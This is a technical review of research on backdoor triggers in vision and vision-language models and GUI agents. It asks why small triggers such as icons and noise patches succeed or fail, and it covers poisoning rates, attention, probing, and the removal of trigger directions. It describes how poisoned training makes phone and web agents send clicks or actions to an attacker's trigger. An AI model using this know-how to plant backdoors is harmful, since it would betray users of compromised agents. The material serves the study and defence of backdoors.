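Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square. The colour of each shape carried one feature, and the size of the shape determined how available that feature was. If the circle's feature was four times as available as the square's, the network relied too heavily on the circle even when the square predicted the label better.

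They also derived an approximate rule for a wide two-layer network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. For example, a feature with a = 4 and a predictivity of only 70% has a product of 2.10, so the network is more sensitive to it than to a feature with a = 1 and a predictivity of 90%, which has a product of 1.28.

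These experiments didn't include backdoor triggers, so applying their results to small triggers takes some inference. A trigger is perfectly predictive and may need little processing, but a small one probably has low availability. Perfect predictivity doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the trigger more than on other features. For a feature that is either present or absent, aμ is half the distance by which it moves the input. A model would therefore rely less on a faint trigger than on a competing feature that moves the input further.

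In most backdoor experiments, though, the trigger is the only feature in the image that predicts the target label. Its small size may slow learning, but the model has no larger feature to use instead.

If a notification's frame appears only in triggered examples, the model can learn that much larger feature instead of the icon. On this account, the false alarms that Luo and colleagues recorded with harmless icons occurred because the model had learned the frame as a shortcut.

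A very small feature can become a shortcut even when it competes with other features. Hermann and colleagues cite work by Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) in which networks classified images by individual pixels that indicated the class, instead of by the images' overall content.

### Why direction matters more than size

Wang and colleagues analyzed backdoor attacks statistically. In their model, the attacker selects a share ρ of the training examples, adds the same vector η to each and labels them all as class 0. The attack succeeds if the poisoned model does about as well on both clean and triggered inputs as an unpoisoned model does on clean ones. They showed that the outcome depends on ρ, the length and direction of η, and the distribution of the clean data.

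A trigger of a given length works best in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If each class follows a multivariate normal distribution, this is the direction with the smallest variance. Triggered inputs land where clean inputs are rare, so the model can learn a new label there without spoiling its other predictions.

Their two-dimensional example has class 1 centred on (−3, 0) and class 0 on (3, 0). Both classes have a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A trigger of length 3 that points up moves class-1 points 4.2 standard deviations, from around (−3, 0) to around (−3, 3), where there is almost no other data. If the same trigger points right, it moves them only 1.7 standard deviations, to around (0, 0), where they mix with the edges of both classes. In simulations with 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%, the error on triggered inputs was lowest for triggers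 at right angles to the line joining the class centres.

The trigger's length matters less when the clean data vary less. If the clean data don't vary at all in the trigger's direction, even a very short trigger succeeds with enough data. If the data are normally distributed, the trigger's squared length has to grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples doubles the logarithm, so the trigger only has to be about 1.4 times as long.

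This fits the earlier formula for the best linear readout, in which a trigger counts for more where the background varies little. It also explains how a trigger that people can't see may still work well. However, Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger shifts every input by the same vector. Luo and colleagues say small icons lack this stability, and a theory that assumes it can't show whether icons have it. Someone who uses app icons as triggers also has little control over the direction of the shift.

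Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger magnitude using small corner patches, 2 by 2 pixels on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 3 by 3 on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 5%, raising the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30 on the 0–255 scale increased accuracy on triggered images from 72% to 99% on MNIST and from 51% to 99% on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST result supports the theory, because the corners of those images are normally black and a higher patch value changes them more. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because, according to the paper, the patch replaces the original pixels. In a colour photograph, a patch with a value of 30 is still almost black and often differs less from the pixels it replaces than a patch with a value of 1 does.

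### A noise patch that redirects clicks

In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest counterpart to the icon experiments. They studied grounding, the step in which a GUI agent finds the screen element that matches a description and returns its coordinates. They pasted a 20 by 20 pixel patch of random noise at a random position in 10% of the grounding examples (6,551 screenshots) and replaced the correct coordinates with the patch's. On a 1080 by 2400 pixel screen, the patch would cover 0.015% of the area, a ninth of what a 60 by 60 pixel icon covers.

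The test counted how often a model returned the patch's position instead of the requested element's. Models trained only on clean data did so in at most 3.3% of cases. The researchers trained the whole model on poisoned data in one version, and in two others they froze either the vision encoder or the language model during that training.

| Model | Whole model trained | Vision encoder frozen | Language model frozen |
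|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.1% | 77.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.8% | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.3% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 57.6% | 61.8% |

Accuracy on clean screenshots hardly changed. LLaVA-NeXT's lower rates may reflect poor localisation rather than a failure to detect the patch. The model found the right element in only about 42% of clean cases, and Ye and colleagues say they trained it too briefly for precise localisation.

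The results with a frozen vision encoder are the strongest evidence against the view that small triggers are drowned out. The encoder had no special training to make triggered screenshots more distinct from clean ones, but the language model still located the patch from the encoder's output alone in 77% to 88% of cases with the three Qwen models.

Training the encoder helped, by 17 percentage points for the 2B model and 6 for the 7B. It also made the backdoor last longer. After the researchers fine-tuned the 2B model on clean phone tasks, the backdoor worked in only 17% and 9% of cases on two sets of tasks in the version with the frozen encoder, compared with 73% and 75% in the fully trained version. The backdoor weakened less in the 7B model, where it still worked in 50% and 61% of cases with the frozen encoder.

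One test suggests that models can still miss small triggers. When Ye and colleagues used the fully poisoned models in agents with a separate planning model, the attack succeeded in 82% to 88% of web tasks but only 39% to 42% of desktop tasks. They suggest that the rate was lower on desktop because those screenshots had a much higher resolution and models shrink large images. Desktop screens in general don't explain the drop, since the same two models sent 97% and 98% of desktop clicks to the patch in the main test.

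### Comparing the two interface studies

Ye and colleagues report 94% to 95% for the fully trained Qwen2-VL models, which seems to conflict with the 37% to 82% that plain poisoning achieved with three icons. The amount of poisoned data probably doesn't explain the difference, because Luo and colleagues generated 5,000 triggered screenshots per icon, not far below the 6,551 with noise patches. But the experiments differ in several other ways, and researchers have varied only some of these separately.

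| Difference | Luo and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image resolution | 1080 by 2400 screenshots, one older model | Various screenshots, newer models | Yes, within each study |
| Trigger texture | App icon | Random noise | No |
| Triggers to tell apart | Three or nine | One | Partly, three against nine |
| Trained components | Language model, when learning actions | Whole model or either part | Yes, by Ye and colleagues |
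| Required answer | A set action for each icon | The trigger's own position | No |
| Carrier | Notification frame | None | No |

Which components were trained may explain much of the gap. The fairest comparison for the icons is the version with the frozen vision encoder, which reached 77% on the 2B model and 88% on the 7B. With plain poisoning, three of the four icon agents came close to those rates, and only OdysseyAgent-Task fell far below them. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because an icon agent would score about 33% by guessing.

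Resolution probably also contributes. Ye and colleagues found that attack success stayed high when they rescaled images to between half and twice their size, but fell when they enlarged them further. Luo and colleagues report success above 87% across different device resolutions, but for their full method rather than plain poisoning. Neither team tested the same trigger in both teams' models, so the effect of the older model's image processing is unknown.

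With one trigger, a model only has to detect whether it is present, but with several icons, it also has to identify which one it is. Moving from three icons to nine gave mixed results, though, so the number of triggers alone doesn't explain the difference.

A trigger's texture could greatly affect how easily a model learns it. Screenshots consist largely of flat colours, text and icons, so random noise may shift the internal vector in a direction where clean screenshots hardly vary. By Wang and colleagues' analysis, such a trigger would be easy to learn. An app icon resembles things that clean screenshots already contain, so it is more likely to shift the vector in a direction where they normally vary. This is a prediction from the theory, and testing it would require comparing noise and icons in the same agent, with the same labels and carrier.

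The noise-patch backdoor may also be easier to learn because of the answer it requires. Grounding training already teaches a model to return the position of something on the screen, and the backdoor only changes which thing's position it returns. An icon's position doesn't help the model choose between "go to the home screen" and "declare the task complete". Even the click action in the icon study has a fixed target, wherever the icon is. A model could therefore be good at locating a small trigger but unreliable at linking the trigger's identity to an arbitrary action.

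## Whether a small trigger is lost in the encoder or present and unread

When a phone agent ignores a trigger icon, the vision encoder may have lost the icon, or the icon may have reached the language model intact without affecting the action. Both failures can produce the same wrong tap, so attack success rates alone can't distinguish them. That requires measurements at several stages inside the model.

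### Four places where the signal can fail

The earliest point at which a small trigger can be lost is resizing. Many vision models accept only images of a limited size, so a large screenshot has to shrink before the encoder processes it. Shrinking by a factor of f roughly averages each block of f by f pixels. A single-pixel trigger then keeps 1/f² of its contrast, or 1/16 when f is 4. A fine checkerboard can turn into flat grey even if it covers a large area. If a triggered and a clean screenshot become identical at this stage, nothing later in the model can distinguish them.

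The signal can also disappear from the encoder's patch tokens. The patch embedding can preserve a trigger, but every later layer adds its output to each token, and these additions may cancel the trigger's contribution.

Classifiers and CLIP-style models can also lose the signal when they reduce the patch tokens to a pooled vector or a summary token.

Finally, the signal may still be present but have no effect on later layers. Suppose a trigger adds (0, 1) to a vector of two numbers, and the next layer computes three times the first number plus zero times the second. A linear probe on the vector can detect the trigger every time, even though the trigger never changes the model's output.

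Each failure calls for a different measurement:

| Where the signal may fail | Measurement | Result that points to this place |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Enlarge the region, once from the original image and once from the shrunken one | Only the enlargement from the original helps |
| Patch tokens | Linear probes on single tokens, layer by layer | Early layers reveal the trigger, later ones don't at any position |
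| Pooled or summary vector | The same probe on the single vector | Patch tokens reveal the trigger, the single vector doesn't |
| Later layers | Swap activations between paired images | Probes find the trigger, but swapping it in doesn't change the output |

Swapping activations requires two images that differ only in the trigger. Researchers run the model on both, save some of the vectors from the triggered image, and insert them at the same place in the run on the clean image. If the clean image now gets the target label, those vectors carry the trigger in a form that later layers use. Inserting the clean vectors into the triggered run shows whether the model needs the triggered ones. To locate the trigger, researchers have to swap only some of a layer's tokens, because replacing all of them makes the rest of the run identical to the triggered one.

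### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe learns from labelled examples which entries of a vector to combine, but the model may never have learned the same combination. A probe can also succeed by detecting another feature that tends to accompany the trigger, rather than the trigger itself.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) recommends a control task in which the same kind of probe is trained on arbitrary labels. If the probe also does well on this task, its accuracy may be due to its own flexibility. The paper also warns against treating a drop in probe accuracy between two layers as the amount of information lost, since a layer may only have changed the information into a form that is harder for the probe to decode.

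Failed probes also need careful interpretation. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to see what scores chance alone would produce. It interprets scores near that level as a sign that the probe could recover little from averaged features, not necessarily that the information is absent.

Averaged features work well for some properties. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), probes on the mean of a vision-language model's image tokens explained 98.8% of the variation in one measure of how steeply a textured surface slanted. The texture is spread over the surface, so many tokens carry evidence of the slant and averaging preserves it. An icon that occupies two tokens is much harder to detect from an average. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how models read diagrams, uses layer-by-layer and position-by-position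 probes, which are better suited to finding such an icon.

### A direction that switches the backdoor on and off

Karayalçin and colleagues went beyond probing by changing the model's internal vectors and weights. They computed the trigger direction, the average shift across n pairs of clean and triggered images, separately at each layer:

r = (1/n) Σ [h(triggered image) − h(clean image)]

Here h is the activation vector at that layer. The researchers computed one version from the summary token alone and another from all tokens joined end to end. With 196 patch tokens, one summary token and 768 numbers per token, the joined version has 197 × 768 = 151,296 entries.

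The tests used 12-layer vision transformers that other researchers had already backdoored, and three datasets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). The triggers included localised patches (BadNets and TrojanNN), a cartoon picture blended into the whole photograph, slight warping (WaNet) and other changes that are hard to see (SSBA and BPP). The main averages cover the 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%.

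The researchers added the direction to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images:

| Intervention | Summary token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Added: clean images given the target class | 67.6% | 93.7% |
| Subtracted: triggered images given their original class | 21.3% | 53.8% |

Without any intervention, only 2.1% of triggered images got their original class.

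The 93.7%, apparently the strongest result, follows partly from the method. The patch embedding is linear, so adding the all-token direction just after it has the same effect as adding the average pixel change to the image. In the earliest layers, where this intervention worked best for fixed triggers, it comes close to pasting the trigger back into the image. The result does show that one fixed shift can stand in for the trigger across many images, as a stable feature requires, but not that the model has condensed the trigger into a single feature.

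Removing the direction from the weights is a more demanding test. For every matrix W that writes into the residual stream, Karayalçin and colleagues computed

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

With r scaled to length 1, this deletes the part of each output that lies along r and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula only works if r has as many dimensions as a single token, so r is presumably the summary-token direction. Attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor therefore depended on one direction in a 768-dimensional space, which the models hardly needed for anything else.

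After the removal, the models assigned 64.7% of triggered images to their original class, still well below their clean accuracy. The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger distorting the image. The result for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-100 fits that explanation, since the patch hides little of the image. At a 5% poisoning rate, the repaired model classified 80.7% of patched images correctly, compared with 81.8% of clean ones.

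The exception was the blended picture on CIFAR-100, where removing the direction lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 99.5% to 53.9% at the same poisoning rate. CIFAR-100 models averaged a 15.9% success rate after the removal, compared with 0.3% for CIFAR-10 and 1.3% for Tiny ImageNet, so they account for nearly all of the remaining 6.7%. The blended picture covers the whole photograph and puts a different fragment in every patch, so the model may have used several directions to detect it. This can't fully explain the result, because the method removed the blended backdoor on CIFAR-10.

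### When the trigger reaches the summary token

Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the additions and subtractions at every layer. For fixed triggers, including localised patches, the all-token direction made the model classify most clean images as the target class from the earliest layers on. The summary-token direction had almost no effect at first, but its effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack.

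At the two higher poisoning rates, the rise for SSBA began around layer 5 or 6 on every dataset. WaNet, SSBA and BPP reached the summary token earlier than fixed triggers. The researchers explain this by saying that these attacks make small changes that the model can detect in each token separately, whereas a fixed trigger requires it to detect particular content at particular positions. The blended picture supports their emphasis on position. It covers the whole image but behaved like the patches because its content is fixed at each point.

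The same difference appeared in two other designs trained on Tiny ImageNet, DeiT-S and Swin-S. With BadNets, the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers, but the single-vector direction worked only in the last few. With WaNet, the single-vector direction began to work around the middle of the network. Swin-S has no summary token, so its single vector was the average over all tokens.

A researcher who examined only the summary token halfway through such a model could conclude that the model had lost the patch, even though the patch tokens still carried it. The patch appears early in the patch tokens, which agrees with the earlier finding that the lowest sections of a frozen convolutional network are enough to recognise a small square.

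Karayalçin and colleagues then compared the trigger direction with the effects of image changes that they had not designed around the trigger. They made these changes with a standard search method that alters an image in small steps to push the model towards a different answer, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The search took 5 steps from clean images and 15 from triggered ones. Searches from triggered images shifted the summary token against the trigger direction in the later layers, often with a cosine below −0.5. Moving the model away from the target class therefore largely reversed the trigger's effect.

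WaNet's trigger is a slight warp of the image, while BadNets' is a visible patch. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, searches that started from clean images and ended in WaNet's target class had a mean cosine of 0.72 with its trigger direction at layer 7. For BadNets the mean was 0.08, no higher than for searches that ended in other classes. A faint perturbation can apparently imitate a warp inside the model much more easily than it can imitate a patch.

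### What these models leave untested

The main limitation, which Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge, is that computing the direction requires already knowing the trigger. Only their separate scan of model weights avoids this requirement.

The 33 models are also a favourable sample. A model with 90% attack success has learned to use its trigger, so it can't show what happens when a trigger fails to register. All three BadNets models on CIFAR-100 fell below the 90% limit, with success rates of 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8%. Removing the direction still lowered all three rates to 0.3% or less, so even a partly learned patch depended on a direction that the researchers could find. It is still unclear whether, in the images on which the attack failed, the patch produced a weaker shift or a normal shift that the later layers didn't use.

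Image size limits the comparison with phone screens. Karayalçin and colleagues don't state the size at which their models received the photographs. CIFAR photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, which would give only four patches of 16 by 16. Standard models of this type take 224 by 224 pixels, so the researchers probably enlarged the photographs sevenfold in each direction. A 3 by 3 pixel square would then measure 21 by 21, larger than a patch, although it would still cover 0.9% of the image. An icon on a phone screen is usually shrunk instead. The study therefore probably shows how a vision transformer handles a trigger larger than a patch, and it doesn't test the effect of shrinking.

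### A trigger object in a model without a backdoor

All of these models had trained on their triggers. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a model without such training. It probed OpenVLA-OFT, which converts camera images and an instruction into robot movements, without changing the model's weights. For each of three objects placed in the robot's surroundings, it counted how many channels, or single entries of the internal vector, a linear probe needed to reach a set accuracy both on scenes with the object and on scenes without it.

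A few channels were enough in the language model's early layers and in several layers of the projector, the small network that passes image features to the language model. Deeper layers generally required more. This is not evidence that the model loses the information, which may be spread over more channels there.

The result suggests that a trigger object can be easy to read from general-purpose visual features before any backdoor training. However, the probe compared scenes with an object to scenes without one. Distinguishing two app icons inside the same notification frame is harder, and a physical object in front of a robot's camera may fill many more patches than an icon.

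### Small details that models misread

Research on ordinary questions about images gives a better idea of what happens at icon scale. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) used TextVQA, a set of questions whose answers are words visible in photographs, and grouped the questions by the share of the image that the answer covered: under 0.5% (773 questions), 0.5% to 5% (2,411), and 5% or more (1,186). An icon that fills 0.14% of a screen would belong in the smallest group.

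The researchers then cut out the smallest square that contained the answer, enlarged it to the model's input size, and supplied it together with the original image. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Small answers | Small, with crop | Large answers | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 | 55.76 | 36.32 | 45.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79 | 69.60 | 45.30 | 53.39 |
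| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 | 69.95 | 50.65 | 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 | 70.35 | 68.60 | 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 | 75.63 | 69.17 | 71.72 |

Without the crop, all five models did worse on small answers than on large ones, and the crop helped more on the small ones. With the crop, four of the models were more accurate on small answers than on large ones, so the small answers were not harder for a reason unrelated to size. The weaker models gained most. GPT-4o gained about 10 percentage points on small answers, and BLIP-2 gained almost 44.

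Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble perceiving small details, but not locating them. In most layers, the four open models attended more to the region with the answer than to an average region of the same size, whether or not they answered correctly.

However, the crop changes several things at once. It restores pixels that resizing removed, spreads the detail over more patches, leaves out most of the surroundings, and shows the model which region matters. Cropping the already shrunken image would help separate these effects, because it would still enlarge the detail and single it out but couldn't restore the lost pixels.

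A test on V*, a set of photographs more than 1,000 pixels across, gives some evidence about the effect of resizing. LLaVA-1.5 receives images at 336 by 336 pixels, so a detail 20 pixels wide in a 2,000-pixel photograph shrinks to about 3 pixels. Zhang and colleagues used the model's attention to choose a region to enlarge, which raised accuracy from 42.41% to 47.64%. When they divided the photograph into blocks and computed attention separately for each one before choosing the region, accuracy reached 62.30%. The model apparently needed a less shrunken view even to find the right region. InstructBLIP benefited less consistently, and dividing the photograph into blocks lowered its accuracy with two of the three ways of choosing a region.

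Shrinking an image can also help a model recognise what it contains. *SemVink* (2025) tested vision-language models on optical illusions that hide a large shape among fine detail. The models missed the shape at high resolution but recognised it once the image was smaller. Averaging neighbouring pixels suppresses fine detail but preserves broad patterns. By the same reasoning, a faint, smooth trigger spread over a whole screenshot could survive resizing better than a sharp icon, even one with far more contrast.

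### Information that the language model does not use

A detail that the encoder preserves may still not affect the model's answer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision encoders with complete vision-language models built on them. They paired four encoders with the same language model and kept the encoders frozen, so each encoder was identical in both tests.

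In one task, the models were given a marked point in one image and had to choose the matching point from four options in another image of the same scene. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared the patch vectors at the marked points and chose the most similar pair. With the DINOv2 encoder, this gave the right answer 81.9% of the time. The complete model scored 17.0%, which was worse than the 25.1% it scored with a blank image. In another task, judging which of two objects was closer to the camera, the encoder alone scored 88.7%, the complete model 65.3%, and the complete model with a blank image 59.7%.

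The encoder test had an advantage in the matching task because the researchers specified which patches to compare. The complete model had to find the marked points and connect them to the answer letters. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding the points.

Fu and colleagues also repeated the direct comparison with image vectors from inside the language model. The information was still available through most layers, though for some tasks it declined sharply in the last one. They then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. In the matching tasks, it also increased attention to the marked points.

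Poisoning is also a form of task training, so it can teach a language model to use a visual feature that it otherwise ignores. For example, the noise-patch attack on GUI agents worked even with a frozen vision encoder.

Several 2026 studies support the finding that models leave visual information unused. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common this is among wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape. Its probe uses the language model's output layer to convert each image token inside the object's outline into a ranking of words. If "red" ranks above the other colours across the layers, the probe counts the colour as present. It also checks for evidence of the object itself.

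By this measure, the model had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Because the probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. To do this, they added noise to the object and recorded how often the probe then reported missing evidence. For LLaVA, the published figures imply a rate of about 69%. The calculation assumes that the probe reports missing evidence at least that often when the evidence really is missing. Since it did so for only 15.6% of the original errors, at most 15.6/69, or about 22.5%, of those errors can lack the evidence.

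The researchers then increased the language model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their distinction, but about three quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained. Increasing attention may be too crude a remedy, or the evidence the probe found may not be in a form the model can use. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also improved accuracy without training, by masking the image to highlight the regions that the model's deeper layers attended to.

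In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP and concluded that a strong language model can also make up for weak visual features. A trigger that looks poorly organised at the encoder's output may therefore become clearer in the language model.

In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the information that models encoded but didn't use was mostly about things without a familiar name. For unfamiliar shapes and faces, probes sometimes recovered much more information than the models used in their answers. If that carried over to triggers, a model should be able to use a TikTok icon more easily than a patch of random noise. Backdoor training removes much of this advantage because it links the pattern directly to an output, so the model doesn't have to name it.

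In AgentRAE, enough of each notification icon must have survived resizing to tell the three apart in most cases, even though the agents derive from the Qwen-VL family, which also struggled with small text. The full training method reached 90% to 96% success with the same icons and agents as plain poisoning, without enlarging the icons. Where plain poisoning fell short, the more likely cause is how the encoder represented the icons or how the language model learned to use them. Probing the tokens at the icon's position before and after plain poisoning would help to decide between the two.

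## Whether attention finds a small trigger

Luo and colleagues attribute the failures of plain poisoning to too little attention to small triggers, but this explanation is untested. If they are right, an agent gives the tokens that contain an icon so little weight that the icon hardly affects its action. The softmax formula shows how this could happen, and researchers have measured attention in other kinds of backdoored models.

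### One token among many

The earlier example with 196 tokens extends to any number N. If the trigger's score exceeds the others, which are all equal, by s, the trigger gets the weight

w = eˢ / (eˢ + N − 1)

| Score lead s | Weight among 196 tokens | Weight among 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 43% | 13% |
| 7 | 85% | 52% |

To get half of the attention among N tokens, the trigger's score must exceed the other tokens' scores by ln(N − 1), which is 5.3 for 196 tokens and 6.9 for 1,024. Being small is therefore a handicap, but five times as many tokens raise the required lead by only about 1.7, and training can raise the trigger's score to make up the difference.

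That learning may start slowly. When s rises by a small amount, w rises by w(1 − w) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 if the trigger already has half of the attention, but about 0.005 if it has 1/196 and 0.001 if it has 1/1,024. Early in training, the same increase in the score therefore changes the weight 50 to 250 times less than it would if the trigger had half of the attention, and a short training run could end before the trigger has a useful lead. Attention could plausibly fail on a small trigger this way, although AdamW would probably also offset part of the slowdown.

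An attention head can also attend to an icon without distinguishing it from other icons. A notification shows its icon in the same part of the frame whichever app sent it, so a head could learn to attend to that spot. If the values it copied for TikTok and Discord were nearly identical, the agent would still confuse the two. An agent that mixes up icons may therefore represent them poorly, even if it attends to exactly the right place.

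### Attention heads that converge

In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attention on clean and triggered images in four vision transformers with backdoors. For each head, they recorded the summary token's attention to each patch. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the attention weights of each pair of heads in a layer and averaged over all pairs. For example, two heads with weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) over three patches have a similarity of 0.26. If both heads put 0.8 on the same patch, their similarity is close to 1.

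Three of the attacks use localised triggers. The last two columns give the average similarity in the layer where it peaks.

| Attack | Model | Trigger | Triggered / clean test images | Similarity, clean | Similarity, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T | One square the size of a patch, top left | 458 / 8,686 | 0.840 | 1.000 |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | Several squares, in different places in each image | 500 / 9,500 | 0.932 | 0.982 |
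| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | One 32 by 32 pixel square, centre | 2,500 / 47,500 | 0.878 | 0.998 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that nearly all attention heads converge on a prominent local trigger. The BadViT square has the same area as one of the image's 196 patches, so its small size evidently didn't prevent the heads from attending to it.

The fourth attack, BadVision, adds a faint pattern to the whole image and targets the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5. Using 100 triggered and 1,900 clean photographs, the researchers measured the entropy of each head's attention, which is low when a head concentrates on a few patches and high when it spreads over many. The variance in entropy between heads rose from 1.04 on clean images to 2.26 on triggered ones. Some heads attended to nearly every patch, while others concentrated on the few where the pattern was most visible.

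The evidence that heads converge on the trigger comes from example attention maps. The similarity scores don't show where the heads attend. Two heads that spread attention evenly over the whole image also have a similarity of 1, and the scores for clean images are already high.

The local triggers also had an advantage that an app icon lacks, because in all three attacks the attacker had optimised the trigger's pixels to provoke a strong response from the model. According to Huang and colleagues, TrojViT's backdoor is in the classification head and leaves the encoder unchanged, so the encoder's attention was never trained to respond to the trigger. The optimised pixels apparently attract attention without that training.

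Not every local trigger produces this pattern either. The DRUPE attack used a patch but trained the encoder to keep its internal representations of triggered images close to those of clean ones. In an additional test of this attack, attention varied more between heads instead of converging.

### A plain green square

The trigger in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was a green square of 32 by 32 pixels near the bottom-left corner of the picture. Its pixels were not optimised, which makes the study a better guide to ordinary small features. The models produce scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph and the relations between them, such as "person in front of car". When the square was present, the models were supposed to describe other objects as "in front of" any car in the picture.

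The models, OvSGTR and RelationFormer, predict each relation from features of the two objects and a vector that collects information about the whole scene. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the attention used to form this vector fell inside the trigger region, averaged over 1,000 images.

| Model and layer | Clean model | Model with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, last layer | 0.17% | 7.7% |
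| RelationFormer, second-to-last layer | 0.44% | 15.3% |
| RelationFormer, last layer | 0.63% | 0.57% |

In the softmax formula above, the first two increases correspond to the trigger's score rising by 3.9 and 3.7 relative to everything else. Both backdoors worked even though more than 80% of the attention still went elsewhere. A trigger doesn't need to get most of the attention, as long as what the model copies from it is distinctive enough.

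The researchers also tested whether the scene vector caused the hidden behaviour. They ran each model on a triggered image but replaced the scene vector with the one from the clean version of the image. They scored the attack by how often the target relation appeared among a model's top 100 predictions for car pairs with the trigger, minus how often it appeared without it. The replacement reduced this score from 59.0 to 0 percentage points in one version of OvSGTR, from 43.3 to 0 in another, and from 43.8 to 1.0 in RelationFormer. They also made the replacement layer by layer in RelationFormer, and the effect was strongest once it included the fifth layer. They consider this consistent with the attention figures, where the trigger stood out in the second-to-last layer but not in the last.

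However, these results come from a special training method that explicitly rewarded the target relation on triggered images and penalised it on clean ones. With plain poisoning, RelationFormer predicted the target relation for 21.4% of car pairs when the square was present and 21.2% when it was absent. It had learned to predict "in front of" more often for cars, but not to associate that answer with the square. Both versions of OvSGTR also failed to learn this association.

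This supports Luo and colleagues' observation that plain poisoning can fail with a small trigger, but it doesn't establish their explanation, because the attention shares describe only the full method. The plainly poisoned models may have ignored the square or attended to it without using it. They also had few examples to learn from, since only 530 training images, or 0.7%, carried the trigger, compared with 5,000 screenshots per icon in AgentRAE. The study does show that attention can find a plain small patch when training pushes the model strongly enough to use it.

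### When the trigger never reaches attention

Attention can only weigh the tokens it receives. If an earlier stage discards the trigger, the softmax sum has no term for it, so attention cannot recover it.

Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) came across such a case in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*. Their models answered questions about photographs, but received only 36 regions of each photograph, selected by a separate object detector. The detector was a standard pretrained model that the attacker couldn't change. The backdoor was meant to fire only when the photograph had a square patch in the centre and the question began with a particular word. The patch was a tenth as wide as the photograph's shorter side.

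In one of the study's illustrations, the detector proposed no region directly around a plain-coloured patch, and the backdoor didn't activate. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it fits the study's other results, in which plain patches often produced no new region, or regions with inconsistent labels such as "sign" or "screen".

Walmer and colleagues also trained models with backdoors that needed only one of the two triggers. Plain patches alone succeeded in 58.6% of cases on average, and patches optimised for the detector in 89.0%. A trigger word alone, which doesn't pass through the detector, always worked. Both kinds of patch were tested on the same types of question-answering model, so most of the difference between them probably comes from what the detector passed on. In this design, a small trigger can fail even when the attention step works correctly.

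Current vision-language models usually receive a full grid of image tokens, which avoids this problem. To save computation, some systems reintroduce a selection stage that drops the tokens with the least attention. *Tango* (2026), a study of efficient video models, found that raw attention in the SigLIP vision encoder can miss salient objects, and that some of the most-attended tokens sit in fixed positions near the corners, usually on background. *Tango* therefore ignores these fixed tokens when choosing which to keep. Without such a correction, a system could keep background tokens and drop those containing a small trigger, unless the encoder had already learned to attend to the trigger. This is a conjecture, since the study did not examine backdoors.

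### Background tokens that store information

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) explained why background patches can attract so much attention. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, about 2% of the output tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens mostly came from patches that looked like their neighbours, such as parts of a plain background.

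Linear probes showed that these tokens had lost much of their local content. A probe identified a token's position in the image with 22.8% accuracy for long tokens and 41.7% for ordinary ones, and reconstruction of the patch's pixels was also less accurate from long tokens. But a single long token held much more information about the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier was right 79.1% of the time using one long token and 17.1% using one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model detects patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

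A trigger on such a patch could be overwritten. This is unlikely for a sharp icon or a bright square, because it differs from its surroundings and doesn't look redundant. A faint, smooth trigger on a plain background is more at risk. A background token that summarises the image could also help a trigger take effect, because the summary may include information about a trigger elsewhere in the image.

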